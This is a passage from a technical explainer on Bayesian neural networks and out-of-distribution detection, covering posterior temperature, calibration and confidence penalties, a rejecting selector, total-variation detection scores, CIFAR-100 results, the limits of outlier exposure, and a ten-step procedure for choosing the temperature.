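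Unfamiliar inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the guarantee does not cover them. If an input belongs to a new class, no prediction set can contain its correct label. Cha and colleagues did not test detection, and a β that gives small sets on familiar inputs may not be good for detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Adding terms to the free energy

Huang and colleagues keep β fixed and add two penalties to the free energy, one for poor calibration and one for confidence on OOD examples:

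F(q) + λ E_q[A(θ)] + γ E_q[C(θ)]

Here A(θ) is the calibration penalty, C(θ) is the confidence penalty, and λ and γ are their weights. The free energy averages both penalties over q, as it does the training loss, so if q could be any distribution, the minimiser would be proportional to p(θ) exp(−[L(θ) + λA(θ) + γC(θ)]/β). The temperature still controls how widely the posterior spreads, but the penalties change which networks have high probability.

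The basic calibration penalty compares the confidence r_i of each training prediction with c_i, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

A(θ) = √[(1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j)]

The kernel k is close to 1 when two predictions have similar confidence and smaller otherwise. Suppose ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.9. If nine are correct, the differences c_i − r_i add up to zero and the penalty is zero. If only five are correct, the differences add up to −4 and the penalty is 0.4, which is the gap between the confidence of 0.9 and the accuracy of 0.5.

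The experiments use a weighted version that averages over correct and wrong predictions separately. For the ten predictions above, this version gives 0.8 in both cases, so a low value does not guarantee good calibration. The penalty also applies to each sampled network separately, but the user sees the average of their predictions, so experiments have to determine its value for the ensemble.

The confidence penalty uses unlabelled OOD images x_i and treats each one as if it had every label once:

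C(θ) = −Σ_i Σ_y log p(y | x_i, θ)

The penalty is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on the OOD images. With two classes, for example, the penalty is 1.39 for equal probabilities and 4.62 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Outlier exposure, a 2018 method by Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary networks. Huang and colleagues add this penalty in a short second stage of training, after the network has learned its main task.

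### The selector

The last part of the method is the selector, a small separate network that determines whether the system accepts an input or declines to answer. It receives the ensemble's average confidence and four measures of how unusual the input's internal features are, such as the distance to the nearest training examples. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the input if this number reaches a threshold.

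Huang and colleagues train the selector on validation images so that confidence matches accuracy among the accepted ones. An extra term discourages it from declining every image. Unlike a rule that declines uncertain inputs, the selector can accept a prediction with a confidence of 0.4 if such predictions are correct about 40% of the time. Adjusting the threshold changes the share of accepted inputs without retraining.

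### Measuring detection by total variation

Huang and colleagues measure detection by comparing the confidence on familiar inputs with the confidence on unfamiliar ones. If p_ID(r) and p_OOD(r) are the two distributions of the confidence r, their total variation distance is

TV = ½ ∫ |p_ID(r) − p_OOD(r)| dr

The detection probability, ½(1 + TV), is the highest possible chance of correctly classifying an input as familiar or unfamiliar from the model's confidence alone, when both kinds are equally common. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

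| Confidence | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 60% | 20% |

In this example, TV is ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the detection probability is 0.7. The best rule labels low-confidence inputs unfamiliar and high-confidence inputs familiar, and it can assign either label to the rest.

This measure can be high even when the AUROC is low. If every unfamiliar input had a higher confidence than every familiar one, the detection probability would be 1, but a detector that flags low confidence would have an AUROC of 0. Finding the best rule also requires knowing the distribution of confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so a detector whose threshold comes from familiar data alone may do much worse.

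### Results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from TinyImageNet. The classifier was a WideResNet-40-2 with a mean-field posterior, and each prediction averaged 20 sampled networks.

Huang and colleagues set β = 0.00035. Their formula uses the summed loss, so this value would give a very cold posterior. If their code averages the loss over each batch, as is usual, the equivalent β for the summed loss over 45,000 training images is 0.00035 × 45,000, or about 16, which is warm. They varied the weights of the added terms but not β, so their experiments do not show which temperature works best with these terms.

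| Addition | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration penalty | ECE of the Bayesian network fell by 50% | some loss of accuracy, no improvement in detection |
| Confidence penalty | detection probability rose to nearly 1 | needs OOD images and can harm predictions on familiar ones |
| Selector, with both penalties | better accuracy, ECE and detection than without the calibration penalty | only when it declined more than half of the familiar images |

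Without either penalty, the Bayesian network had a lower ECE than an ordinary network and detected unfamiliar images somewhat better, but its confidence on these images was still spread almost evenly over the whole range. Increasing the calibration penalty lowered the ECE but did not reliably improve detection. The confidence penalty raised detection to nearly 1 for both ordinary and Bayesian networks, so this gain came from the OOD images and not from the posterior. The Bayesian network was still more accurate at the same level of detection.

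When the complete method declined about half of the familiar images, it improved accuracy by 25%, lowered the ECE by 20% and improved detection by 50% compared with an ordinary network. If the accepted images are easier than the rest, the accuracy gain comes partly from selecting them. Declining half of all familiar inputs would also be impractical for many uses.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) extends these experiments to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with LSUN scenes as the unfamiliar images. This easier task needed fewer rejections. When the selector declined 30% of the familiar images, accuracy on the rest was about 99% and the detection probability was nearly 1. On CIFAR-100, the thesis reports that the Bayesian network stores 4.5 million numbers, compared with 2.25 million for an ordinary network, and that a prediction with 20 sampled networks takes about 23 times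 as much computation. The selector adds almost no storage or computation.

### When the training outliers are the wrong ones

The near-perfect detection on TinyImageNet shows only that a network can learn to recognise a known kind of unfamiliar input, not that it would recognise another kind. Huang and colleagues randomly divided the TinyImageNet images into 6,000 for the confidence penalty and 4,000 for the detection test. The test images were new to the network, but they came from the same collection and the same classes as the training outliers.

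Tests with different outliers are less encouraging. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, using photographs of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most collections with new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look nothing like the photographs. The training also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it should have classified.

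*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as training outliers, then tested detection on separate datasets. Standard outlier exposure averaged an AUROC of 0.858 and an FPR95 of 69%. A modified version lowered the FPR95 to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808. Both results are far from the near-perfect detection on TinyImageNet, although the classifiers and measures differ.

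One explanation is that the network learns superficial differences between two collections, such as their picture style, instead of what makes an input unfamiliar. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the shift between data sets. Inputs close to the familiar classes are especially difficult, because even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions that matter. *BootOOD* (2025) therefore creates artificial outliers from the internal features of familiar images instead of using real ones. This removes the need to collect outliers, but the artificial ones still depend on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, describes knowing the OOD distribution in advance as a strong assumption that is difficult to meet in practice.

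### A procedure for choosing the temperature

None of the methods compared above finds the best temperature for unknown inputs, but a developer can avoid the most common mistakes. The basis for each step is in brackets.

1. List the unfamiliar inputs that would do the most harm, and decide whether a known class in an unusual style should count as one. (Judgement.)
2. Check how the software scales the loss, and work out which coefficient corresponds to β = 1. (Mathematics.)
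3. Choose the inference method and the detection score before fine-tuning β, since both choices can change the results considerably, and include a single-network detector in the comparison. (Evidence.)
4. Train at β = 1 and at several values on both sides, for example from 0.001 to 10 in factors of ten. If training uses KL annealing, each run must end at its own target value. Discard temperatures with an unacceptable NLL or accuracy on validation data. (Evidence that temperature affects these measures; judgement about the range and the limits.)
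5. Collect several kinds of stand-in for the unfamiliar inputs, such as images from other sources and classes withheld from training. Measure detection on them at each remaining temperature. Use some kinds to choose β and keep the others for a final test. (Evidence that detection needs its own measurement; judgement that the stand-ins are similar enough to the real thing.)
6. Prefer a temperature that works reasonably well on every kind of stand-in to one that is excellent on a single kind. (Judgement.)
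7. If the chosen ensemble is poorly calibrated, compute the detection score first and then apply softmax temperature scaling to the reported probabilities only. The scaling cannot affect a score that the system has already computed. (Mathematics.)
8. Train with OOD examples only if similar inputs are likely in use. Test the result on a kind of OOD input that was absent from training, and check the accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance has changed. (Evidence.)
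9. Set the detection threshold on fresh familiar data, at a false-alarm rate that users can tolerate. (Evidence, as long as the familiar data do not change.)
10. Once the system is in use, have people inspect a random sample of the accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones, because the unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses are all among the accepted. (Judgement.)
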